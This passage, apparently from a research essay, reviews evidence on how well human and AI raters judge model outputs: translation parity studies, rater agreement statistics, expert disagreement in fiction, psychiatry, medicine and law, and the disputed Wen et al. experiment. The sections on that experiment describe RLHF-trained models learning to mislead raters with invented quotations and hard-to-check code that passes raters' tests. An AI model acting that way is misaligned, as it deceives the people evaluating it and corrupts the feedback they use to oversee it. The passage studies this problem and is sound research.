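The majority votes exclude papers with tied votes. The winning model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model trained on 4,479 examples. In the other fields, the best fine-tuned models scored between 55.0% and 85.5%. Training one small commercial model cost about $10 per field.

"Correct" here means that the judge named the tier of the journal that published the paper. Editors normally see the methods and results as well, so a paper with an ordinary idea may reach a leading journal because its data are excellent. The experts agreed moderately well on which papers were better but hardly at all on where one tier ended and the next began. The fine-tuned models were trained on thousands of examples of where those boundaries lay, so part of their advantage comes from knowing the journal ranking, not from judging ideas better.

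Comparing two papers is closer to what an AI judge does in RLHF, and it avoids much of this problem. Across 300 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the paper from the higher tier 76.0% of the time without fine-tuning and 84.3% with it. Three frontier models scored between 74.0% and 78.7%, much better than you would expect from their scores on tiers.

The reason frontier models did so much better on these pairs than on *TASTE* is unclear. Papers in leading and minor journals may differ in topic and theory in ways that a model recognizes from its general training. The *TASTE* proposals all came from one model, which probably made them more alike.

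Gong and colleagues also suggest letting the model decide the cases where it is most confident and having people decide the rest. When they kept only the most confident tenth of the fine-tuned models' predictions, accuracy averaged 94.6% across the eight fields, with a low of 81.7% in political science. The same rule would fail with GPT-5.5, whose stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 63 percentage points. A developer therefore has to test whether a judge's confidence matches its accuracy before relying on it.

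Sending the uncertain cases to people helps only if people judge them better than the models do. In management, the experts' majority vote was much less accurate than the fine-tuned models, and the experts' confidence did not indicate when they were right. By this measure, at least, there is little reason to expect experts to do better on the uncertain cases.

### Keeping the judge up to date

A judge trained on past decisions can go out of date, as a reward model can. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management papers from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on papers published after June 2025. It got 46.7% right, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent papers. The older training set was also smaller, which may explain some of the difference. But the model also put papers in the top tier about 50% too often, which the researchers think happened because journals had become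 more selective.

A change in how the text is written can lower a judge's accuracy more than a change in standards. When the researchers shortened the descriptions to brief statements of the idea, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, while that of the larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. A developer who compared them on the original descriptions would have picked the smaller model, whose accuracy fell much more when the writing changed. This matters because a policy's writing changes constantly during training.

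The quickest remedy is to add descriptions of new faults to the judge's instructions as people notice them. Retraining the judge takes longer but may work better, as it did for Ye and Benton's proxy judge. Xu's team worked with fixed datasets, but a developer could repeat their method on each checkpoint's outputs and use the human labels to retrain the judge. If people labeled 6% of the comparisons, a batch of 50,000 new ones would need 3,000 human labels.

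Those labels would not show how accurate the judge is overall, because people would see mainly the pairs that already looked doubtful. To find errors in the AI labels that looked safe, the developer also needs people to judge a random sample from each checkpoint without seeing the AI's answers. If the judge and the raters agree about 80% of the time, 400 random pairs are enough to estimate that rate to within about four percentage points. A sudden fall in agreement would show that something had changed, and the developer could then have people review the disagreements to see whether the judge or the raters were wrong.

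## Whether ordinary raters fail as outputs improve

Paying for experts makes sense only if ordinary raters can no longer do the job. Machine translation has the longest record on this question. Researchers have compared translation systems since 2006 at an annual event now called the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). People judge the outputs, and the experts are clearly professional translators. The systems in the earlier studies learned from existing human translations, not from raters' judgments, so if raters struggled with them, it wasn't because the systems had learned to please raters.

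### Crowd workers and the claim of parity

WMT and others used crowd workers because they cost less than translators. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) points out that the evidence for this practice came from older, weaker systems. One study from 2009 found that the pooled judgments of crowd workers were very similar to those of people who built translation systems, though most of those people were not professional translators. Another, which used systems from 2012, found crowd workers adequate if someone checked their work. Neither result shows that crowd workers could judge translations that are much better.

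In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual crowd workers had scored translations of single sentences, shown in random order, from 0 to 100. Their scores for the system and for professional human translations did not differ significantly.

In *Attaining the Unattainable*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) had new raters judge the same translations. Two were professional translators, and three were language-technology researchers who spoke both languages but had no translation qualifications. They read the sentences in order, with the neighboring source sentences in view, and ranked the human, Microsoft and Google Translate versions of each. The table covers the 299 sentences originally written in Chinese. A statistical method converted the rankings into scores on a single scale, where higher is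 better.

| | Two professionals | Three non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google Translate | −3.46 | −2.27 |
| Agreement within the group (Cohen's kappa) | 0.254 | 0.130 |

The professionals ranked the human translation significantly above Microsoft's. The non-experts also ranked the human translation first, but the difference was not significant. Both groups easily recognized Google's as the worst.

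If the non-experts had only been less reliable, with a lower β, both of their gaps should have been smaller than the professionals' by about the same proportion. Their gap between the two machines was 31% smaller, but their gap between the human translation and Microsoft's was 63% smaller. This is roughly what we would expect if they missed particular qualities of good translation, but with only five raters it could be chance. All three non-experts were also native Chinese speakers judging English, while one of the professionals was a native English speaker. Even the professionals often disagreed with each other (kappa = 0.254).

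The parity claim had another weakness besides the choice of raters. Half of Microsoft's Chinese sentences were translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. On those sentences, Toral and colleagues' raters slightly preferred Microsoft's output to the human translation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Hiring professionals would not have been enough either. When Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators which version of isolated sentences better conveyed the meaning, they chose the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, a difference that was not significant. When the translators judged whole articles, they chose the machine translation 37% of the time and the human one 52%. In one article, the system called the same event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the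 next. A rater who sees only one of those sentences cannot notice the inconsistency.

Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, checked three more claims, from the 2019 contest, and got mixed results:

- From English to Russian, translators preferred the human version to the machine's by 42% to 34%, and non-translators preferred it by 46% to 36%. The non-translators showed no sign of failing.
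- From English to German, neither group had a significant preference, so the claim of parity survived.
- From German to English, two translators preferred one of the human versions to the machine's, by 46% to 34% and 57% to 35%. The only non-translator preferred the machine by 66% to 19%.

The German-to-English result is dramatic, but it comes from one person, who can't represent ordinary raters in general. Agreement was also mixed, with translators agreeing more than non-translators on German (a kappa of 0.326 against 0.266) but no more on Russian (0.239 against 0.238).

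### The same scale in different hands

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger comparison from Google. Crowd workers and professional translators scored human translations and the output of the best systems from the 2020 contest on the same scale from 0 to 6. A separate pool of six professionals for each language pair marked every error they found, up to five per segment. A major error usually added 5 points and a minor one 1 point, so lower scores are better on this measure.

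| | Crowd workers (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | Professionals (error points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | | |
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Worst machine | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| **Chinese to English** | | | |
| Best human translation | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Best machine | 5.11 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| Worst machine | 4.83 | 3.89 | 5.85 |

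In German, the professionals saw a gap of 1.21 between the best human and machine translations, while the crowd workers saw a gap of 0.20. In English, the crowd workers gave their highest score to a machine that the professionals ranked seventh out of ten.

For both language pairs, crowd workers and professionals agreed on which two systems were the worst and in what order, but they disagreed about the better translations. No study followed the same raters while systems improved, so this is about the closest the translation evidence comes to showing that ordinary raters fail *because* outputs get better.

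Carelessness may explain some of the crowd workers' difficulty, since people who click without reading also produce scores that are close together. But the crowd workers also seem to have had a consistent preference. Linguists had made one of the German translations deliberately free by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. The professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation, while the crowd workers ranked it fifth and WMT's own raters ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easy to check against the source. In OpenAI's early summarization project, raters seem to have approved of copied sentences for the same reason. A policy trained with a reward model based on such ratings would learn to translate word for word.

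WMT's official scores had a low correlation with the professionals' error counts for German and a negative one for English. Most automatic metrics, which are programs that score a translation without a human rater, matched the professionals' ranking better than WMT's human scores did. The rating method contributed to this, along with the raters' skill. Those who judged the English outputs compared them with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original, so they may have penalized good translations for using different words.

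These comparisons assume the professionals are correct, and no independent measure of translation quality exists to confirm that. The best support for this assumption is that two separate pools of professionals, one giving scores and the other marking errors, ranked the systems in nearly the same order.

### When the machines pull ahead

By 2024, WMT no longer relied on anonymous crowd workers in the same way, but its annotators still worked fast. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) asked 13 professional linguists to judge, without time pressure, English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 contest. The linguists compared a human translation with those of seven leading systems. They took a median of 6.3 minutes per segment and found 4.66 errors per segment, compared with 34 seconds and 0.65 errors in WMT's evaluation.

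On the same segments, WMT's annotations showed no statistically significant differences in overall score among seven of the eight translations, while the linguists' scores separated the eight into seven levels.

Closer inspection favored the human translation in the earlier studies, but here the results were mixed. By error points, WMT's annotators ranked it first, while the linguists ranked it third, behind two machines. The linguists rated two machines above it for accuracy but rated it best for fluency. So the machines may now convey the meaning better than the human translator while still writing less natural Russian, a difference that a single overall score doesn't show. Most of the researchers work for Yandex, whose system was among the seven, but it came fifth in both sets of overall scores.

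The linguists differed from WMT's annotators in qualifications, instructions and time, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. A third group, native Russian speakers with advanced English but no required translation experience, helps a little. They followed nearly the same procedure as WMT's annotators but found 3.34 errors per segment, much closer to the linguists' count than to WMT's.

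A follow-up study, *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), more clearly separates the effect of raters' qualifications from that of their instructions. Professional linguists and assessors without translation training used the same procedure to mark errors in 600 translations. The researchers compared each group's work with annotations by other linguists.

| Who judged | Share of the linguists' errors found | Share of the serious errors found | Picked the better of two translations |
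|---|---|---|---|
| Another professional linguist | 46.8% | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| Assessors who saw translations side by side | 39.3% | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| WMT annotators | 12.3% | 26.6% | 42.7% |
| Three AI models combined | 60.3% | 82.0% | 69.3% |

The assessors did worse than the linguists, but only by about 7 percentage points when picking the better translation. WMT's annotators were far behind both. They mostly overlooked errors and seldom invented them, since the linguists confirmed 61.9% of the errors WMT's annotators marked, a higher share than for any other group in the table. WMT's annotators picked the better translation less than 50% of the time, perhaps because annotators who mark few errors leave many pairs tied.

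The small gap between linguists and assessors matters more to a developer than the large one. People without professional training came fairly close to the experts once they had the experts' instructions and could compare translations directly, so much of what looks like a lack of expertise in large evaluation campaigns may come from how the campaigns organize the work. Experts have limits too, since one linguist found fewer than half of the errors another had marked. The combined AI models found more of those errors than the linguist did, at roughly a twentieth of the cost, but they were less accurate at picking the better translation.

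WMT also changed its methods for the 2025 contest. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers used professional annotators and, where they had enough text, chose passages that are hard to translate. The human translation reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 14. Either the best machines now often translate better than the people WMT hires, or professional annotators have begun to miss flaws in the machines' output. The slower judgments from 2024 suggest that the machines' lead is at least partly real for accuracy, if not for style.

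Human judgment was still useful in 2025. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all except one language pair, but professional annotators placed it considerably lower than the best systems. This result is consistent with over-optimization against an automatic score, although the rankings alone can't establish the cause.

### A direct test in preference training

The translation studies show that raters struggle to judge better outputs, but they offer little evidence about what happens when training rewards whatever raters approve of. Wen and colleagues tested this directly in their disputed experiments, using problems with known answers so that they could count the raters' mistakes without relying on other raters.

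In the reading task, a model received a question about a story, with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers trained them with three different rewards:

- For reading, one reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such stories.
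- For reading, another learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots' answers.
- For programming, the reward was simply whether a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The researchers had noticed that raters usually wrote two or three simple tests of their own, and this reward matched the raters' verdicts almost as well as one rater's verdicts matched another's.

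After a trial stage removed careless raters, 35 people hired online judged the reading answers and ten students judged the programs. The online raters had three minutes per answer. They could consult the story, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read in that time. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters did not know whether an output came from before or after training, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct judgments.

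| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Incorrect outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but raters approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it could answer doesn't explain the rise. A lack of effort doesn't explain it either, since the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. In each of the three experiments, at least 71% of the raters made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, though the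 programming result is barely significant with only ten students.

Raters who were only guessing would be wrong about 50% of the time, so an error rate of 58.5% suggests that something was pushing them toward the wrong verdict. The figure is imperfect evidence of this because the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection, so an "unsure" response to a correct answer was recorded as an error.

Changes in the outputs partly explain this. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were consistent and included convincing but invented quotations or statistics. The programs became harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated logic. In one example, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the full test set, and its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. The later program passed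 26.8% of the full test set but every test the rater wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead of an imitation of human approval. Those models became more accurate, and raters' approval of their wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading behavior.

### The dispute over the experiment

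Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to extend this work but got an odd result, which led to their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they repeated the reading experiment, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. Even the published starting model answered B in 88.5% of cases. They looked through the code and found several problems.

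The most damaging one is that neither reward model for the reading task was given the story. Each received only the question, the possible answers and the policy's argument, so it could not check quotations or determine which answer was right, and could only reward arguments for sounding convincing.

The policy also received only a small part of the story, because the code cut the text off after fewer than 500 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average story. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to settle the question. Without that information, a policy can still learn to argue well but can't learn to answer correctly.

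In the programming task, the code shortened many problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have led the model to write dense code, which was one reason the later programs were hard to judge.

The control experiment with true correctness would not have revealed the missing story, because it used the correct answers in place of the reward model. It could test whether the rest of the training worked, but not whether the reward model had the information it needed.

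The critics then corrected the version of the reading experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. With the story available, answering correctly was evidently a good way to earn reward.

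A further run complicates their explanation. They kept the new model and the reasoning step but again cut the stories and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they had expected, but there was no reward hacking, which they define as accuracy falling while the reward rises. They still write that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original experiment. If it had been, cutting and hiding the stories again should have brought the hacking back. The new model or the reasoning step must have mattered too, and they did not test these separately.

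Their definition also leaves out the effect that worried Wen and colleagues. If a policy's wrong answers grow more convincing, it can become more misleading without becoming less accurate. In the run with the faults restored, the reward rose while accuracy barely changed, which is compatible with this effect. But the run had no human raters, and only they could have shown whether the effect occurred.

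Chandna, Fluri and Carroll acknowledge most of these gaps. They corrected only one of the three experiments, partly because each run took about three days on eight high-end processors. They say an incentive to mislead has already appeared in products trained on user feedback, but they doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the incentive is when developers train on feedback from hired raters.

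Wen's team replied that it deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. It also said that cutting off long inputs is common in training software and among companies with less computing power. It still describes the misleading behavior as unintended.

The first part of this reply reasonably describes some real labeling, since a rater with three minutes can't read the story. But the paper presents the experiment as standard practice and does not explain the choice. An appendix omits the story from the listed inputs of both the reward model and the policy, even though the policy received part of it, so readers could hardly have worked out that the two models' inputs differed. The defense of the shortened inputs is weaker. A company might well cut off some long texts, but it would have little reason to train a model on questions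 the model mostly can't answer.

Still, the faults weaken the experiment as evidence about ordinary training more than as evidence about people. The raters were real people with the full text of the story, and they approved more wrong answers after the model's training than before. The study is therefore still evidence that a policy can learn to mislead people when its reward can't distinguish true claims from plausible ones.

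### Outgrown, misled, or both

There is fairly strong evidence, at least in translation, that outputs can improve beyond what ordinary raters can judge reliably. That evidence applies mainly to the best systems and to raters who work quickly with little instruction. It is less certain whether the same happens with chatbots, because no comparable record exists for them. The evidence that optimization misleads raters comes mostly from one experiment with a reward model given poor information.

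The translation systems improved, but they weren't trained on their raters' approval. The models that Wen and colleagues trained were, and they gained approval without improving. RLHF is supposed to raise both quality and approval, and none of these studies measures raters' errors when that happens. One problem could plausibly lead to the other, since a reward model trained on judgments from raters who can't check an output is in much the same position as one that wasn't given the story.

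A developer can test for both by taking pairs of outputs from each checkpoint, one known to be correct and the other known to be wrong, and asking ordinary raters and experts to choose between them. If ordinary raters' accuracy falls toward 50% while experts' stays high, ordinary raters can no longer reliably tell which output is correct. If their accuracy falls clearly below 50%, they are favoring the wrong outputs.

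## Whether disagreement between raters is error or a difference of standards

The choice formula treats disagreement as error about a shared standard. If raters want different things, neither finding a more reliable rater nor asking more people will resolve the disagreement. When raters disagree about a new checkpoint, the developer therefore needs to know whether they are making errors or applying different standards. The usual measures of agreement don't distinguish between the two, and they can fall even when the raters haven't changed.

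### Kappa can fall while the raters stay the same

Suppose two raters check outputs for faults, and each is right 90% of the time on any output. Both are right on 81% of outputs and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If half the outputs are faulty, each rater calls half of all outputs faulty, so the agreement expected by chance is 50% and Cohen's kappa is 0.64.

Now suppose training has removed most of the faults, so that only 5% of outputs have one. Each rater flags 14% of outputs, about two thirds of them by mistake. Two people who each flagged 14% at random would agree 76% of the time, so the raters' 82% agreement is only slightly better than chance, and kappa drops to 0.25. A developer who tracked only kappa might replace two raters who were as accurate as before. The low kappa does reflect a real problem with the labels, since most of the flags are now false alarms, but new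 raters with the same accuracy would produce just as many.

In *FFE-HALLU*, Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) asked six models to translate English idioms into equivalent Persian ones. Two native speakers labeled each translation as correct, as a real idiom with the wrong meaning, or as hallucinated, which meant that the model had translated word for word or invented an idiom.

| Model | Hallucinated translations | Annotators' agreement | Cohen's kappa |
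|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 90.2% | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31% | 91.2% | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 92.2% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 88.1% | 0.77 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76% | 89.1% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94% | 95.9% | 0.58 |

The annotators agreed most often on Qwen3's translations, yet kappa was lowest there. Nearly all of those translations were hallucinated, so two people who gave that label almost every time would often agree by chance, and kappa corrects for that. The same thing happens when nearly all outputs are good. Hosseini and colleagues discuss only the raw agreement, and conclude that invented idioms are easy to recognize while better models produce more borderline cases. That is plausible, but someone who looked only at kappa would have concluded that Qwen3's translations were the hardest to agree on.

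The same study's other human-labeled task, in which models had to find an idiom for a given meaning, is not a good example because its reported figures are inconsistent. The annotators again agreed on 94% of Qwen3's answers, with a reported kappa of 0.58. But only about 69% of those answers were hallucinated, which implies a chance agreement of around 54% and a kappa of about 0.87.

Another weakness of raw agreement is that it rises when the right label is obvious. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), five people compared each model's reply in a conversation with a professional writer's reply. Agreement was similar across the models, with an average kappa of 0.33. It was highest for two sets of test replies, one chosen at random and the other paraphrased from the writer's own.

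Comparisons between two outputs mostly avoid the problem with kappa. If the developer shows the outputs in random order, each side wins about half the time, so chance agreement stays near 50%. Agreement still falls when the outputs become closer in quality, so the developer needs a separate check on the raters, such as OpenAI's check for labeler drift.

### The same split can come from error or from standards

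If 60% of raters prefer output A to output B, they may share a standard by which A is slightly better, with each rater having a 60% chance of picking it. Or they may have different standards, with 60% always preferring A and 40% always preferring B. Two raters chosen at random agree 52% of the time either way, so measuring agreement between raters on this pair cannot distinguish the two cases.

Asking the same raters again can show whether their disagreement comes from error or from different standards. If raters split 60–40 between two outputs because of error alone, and they have forgotten their first answers, they will repeat their choice 52% of the time. If the split comes entirely from different standards, they will repeat their choice every time. Most real cases will fall in between.

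Adding raters makes a majority vote more certain only when they share a standard. Otherwise, the vote stays split 60 to 40, and a reward model trained on it learns that A is slightly better, which none of the raters believes. An algorithm that estimates each rater's reliability, β, could also mistake someone with a minority standard for an unreliable rater and stop asking them.

Few studies have people judge the same outputs twice, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from whether people differ in a consistent direction, what reasons they give, and what happens to their disagreement when the outputs change.

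### Fiction that divided experts and lay readers, then didn't

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 trained writers competed with language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Nearly all the writers had or were working toward a master's degree in creative writing from a leading American program. For each author, three writers each wrote an excerpt of 200 to 450 words, using 20 sample passages, notes on the author's style and a description of the scene. They had no time limit and received $75 per excerpt. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one excerpt per author from the same instructions.

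The researchers then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time, and had it write new excerpts. The first stage produced 150 pairs of human and AI excerpts, and the second produced 90.

The 28 writers were also the expert judges, but none judged their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people recruited through Prolific. No judge knew which excerpts came from a model. Three experts and five lay judges assessed each pair, and the majority in each group decided. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt.

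| | Prompted models | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Writing quality** | | |
| Experts | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Lay judges | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| **Closeness to the author's style** | | |
| Experts | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay judges | 47.3% | 80.0% |

On writing quality, experts at first preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs, but later preferred the AI excerpt in 62.2%. The gap between experts and lay judges shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. Chakrabarty and Dhillon write that lay judges consistently preferred AI writing. This is slightly too strong, because lay judges chose the prompted models' excerpts for quality in only 56% of pairs, which was not a clear preference, and they slightly favored the human excerpts on style.

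*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment with the same 28 experts, so it can't count as a second confirmation. But it has 516 lay readers, which makes the estimates of lay preferences more precise. These readers did prefer the quality of the prompted models' writing. After fine-tuning, an expert had an estimated 58% chance of choosing the AI excerpt for quality and a lay reader 70%, a statistically significant difference. So the gap between experts and lay readers narrowed a great deal but probably didn't close.

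Random error can't explain the first result, in which experts preferred the human excerpts and lay readers preferred the AI ones. If lay readers had shared the experts' standard and only been less reliable, they would still have preferred the human excerpts, but by a smaller margin.

The reasons lay and expert judges gave suggest that they valued or noticed different things. Lay judges tended to praise writing that was smooth, well organized and easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations about the narrator's perspective, the imagery and how particular sentences worked. One lay judge complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace. That is a poor judgment of style, because Wallace was known for long sentences, but it isn't a mistake as a report of whether that person enjoyed reading the excerpt.

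Fine-tuning seems to have removed what the experts disliked. A program for detecting AI writing flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts were less likely to choose those the program scored as more like AI writing, while lay readers were much less sensitive to this. Features such as clichés accounted for about 16% of the effect on experts before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterward. Both groups may have kept their standards but had less to disagree about.

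This is the reverse of the pattern in translation, where crowd workers and professionals agreed about the worst systems and disagreed about the better ones. A developer therefore can't assume that experts and ordinary raters who agree at one checkpoint will agree at the next, or that a gap between them will persist.

Kappa can rise substantially even when raw agreement barely changes. The experts' kappa for writing quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67 after fine-tuning, but their choices had also become more evenly divided between human and AI writing, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. If the researchers calculated kappa from those choices, and individual experts split roughly as the majorities did, raw agreement rose only from about 83% to 85%. The lay judges' kappas in the 2026 paper were between 0.07 and 0.22, so they hardly shared a standard of their own.

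### Experts who differ in a consistent direction

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), psychiatrists disagreed much more than the writers did. The team wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message. Three certified psychiatrists practiced together for 90 minutes, then separately scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

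The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries" (how clearly the response stated the limits of an AI) to 0.295 for active listening. Researchers commonly treat values below 0.40 as poor. Even the average of the three psychiatrists' scores had a reliability of 0.22 to 0.56.

Expert A gave higher scores than Expert C in 52% of cases and lower scores in 15%. On boundaries, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. C explained in an interview that a response deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both experts understood the task but had different views of what an AI owes its users.

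Jafari and colleagues therefore doubt that more practice or discussion would produce agreement. One of the psychiatrists would have to abandon a defensible view, and the agreement might reflect group pressure rather than better judgment. This argument is convincing for boundaries, but the evidence is weaker for the other qualities. The psychiatrists explained their approaches only after scoring, and only one person represented each approach, so the study can't separate the effect of an approach from that person's habits.

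The low correlations also overstate the problem for RLHF, because the team's measure counts a steady difference in strictness as disagreement. If one psychiatrist scores every response a point higher than another does, their scores always differ, but they still rank the responses the same way, and RLHF mostly uses comparisons. The team also reports a negative value for boundaries on another measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and concludes that some raters scored low when others scored high. But a steady difference in strictness can produce a negative alpha without any such reversal.

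Still, some differences would carry over to comparisons. Suppose one response is warm and suggests a therapist, while another is clumsier but reminds the user that it comes from an AI. Expert C would probably pick the second for its boundaries, and Expert A might well pick the first.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses to hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about those on ADHD. Their disagreement also depended on the model. On boundaries, their scores differed from their average by 0.92 points for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Grok-4. A measure of disagreement from one model may therefore not apply to another, or to a later checkpoint of the same model.

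### Physicians with clearer criteria

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. Usually two physicians judged each case, deciding whether a model's response met a particular criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If every disagreement came from independent errors about a correct answer, each physician would be right about 87% of the time.

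Differences in strictness like those among the psychiatrists seem to explain little of the physicians' disagreement. The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was random. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the rate of disagreement barely changed.

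The form of the question probably explains much of the contrast. The psychiatrists gave a numerical score for a broad quality, such as empathy, while the physicians answered yes or no about a stated criterion. If the criterion says that a response must tell the user to call an ambulance, a doctor's general strictness matters less. A developer can get more agreement this way, but then the people who write the criteria, rather than the raters, choose the standard.

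A different source of disagreement was missing information. Physicians had separately marked which questions lacked context or were ambiguously worded, and which involved real medical uncertainty:

| Type of question | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference to disagreement between doctors. Doctors can agree that a response describes an open question fairly. But if a user asks about a drug dose without giving the patient's age, one doctor may imagine an adult and another a child. Neither has made an error, and they may share a standard, but they are judging the response for different patients.

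One of the psychiatrists described the same difficulty, saying, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Part of what looked like a difference of philosophy in that study may have come from the psychiatrists imagining different users. A developer could easily test this by telling raters who the user is and checking whether they still disagree.

That won't remove all the disagreement, since real users leave out details that a good response may have to ask for. Physicians disagreed most on criteria about whether the response sought more context, doing so in 30% of cases. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

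Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed about those in between. Part of this pattern is automatic because they measured quality from the same physicians' judgments, but a weaker version remained when they corrected for that. The same raters could therefore disagree more as a policy's answers go from bad to borderline, then less as the answers become clearly good.

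### Agreement where there is no right answer

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) found that professors disagreed less on contract law questions that have no correct answer than on those that have one. Sixteen professors from 14 American law schools wrote short answers to questions that first-year students might ask. They then made 2,918 blind comparisons, each time choosing the answer they would rather give a student. The AI answers came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which could consult the course textbook.

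The AI answers won about 75% of their comparisons with professors' answers. All 16 judges preferred the AI answers overall, and the lowest rate for any judge was 56%. The judges flagged 12.1% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 3.5% of the AI answers. The professors had aimed to write each answer in three minutes or less without research, so their answers were not their best work, but they resembled what a student would get after class.

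Agreement between judges was highest on policy questions, such as whether a legal rule is a good one, at about 77%. It was about 68% on questions about particular cases or statutes, and 65% on both legal doctrine and hypothetical cases. Salinas and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared professional standard.

Some of the agreement comes from the professors' shared preference for AI answers. Two judges who each picked the AI answer 76% of the time and shared no other standard would agree on about 64% of comparisons. Agreement was much higher than that only on the policy questions, but it was usually well above the more detailed benchmark the researchers used for each question. The professors clearly shared some standards even though the questions had no single right answer. Only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part, and professors at top-ranked schools were overrepresented, so the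 wider profession may agree less.

Data firms often have the same expert write example answers and judge answers. These professors agreed fairly well on which answers were better, even though their own usually lost. A developer might therefore keep such experts as judges after it has stopped paying them to write.

### Whether experts agree with themselves

Asking experts to repeat a judgment gives the most direct evidence of error. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry who had scored business ideas that models developed from patents. About three months later, the experts rescored some of the ideas. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one.

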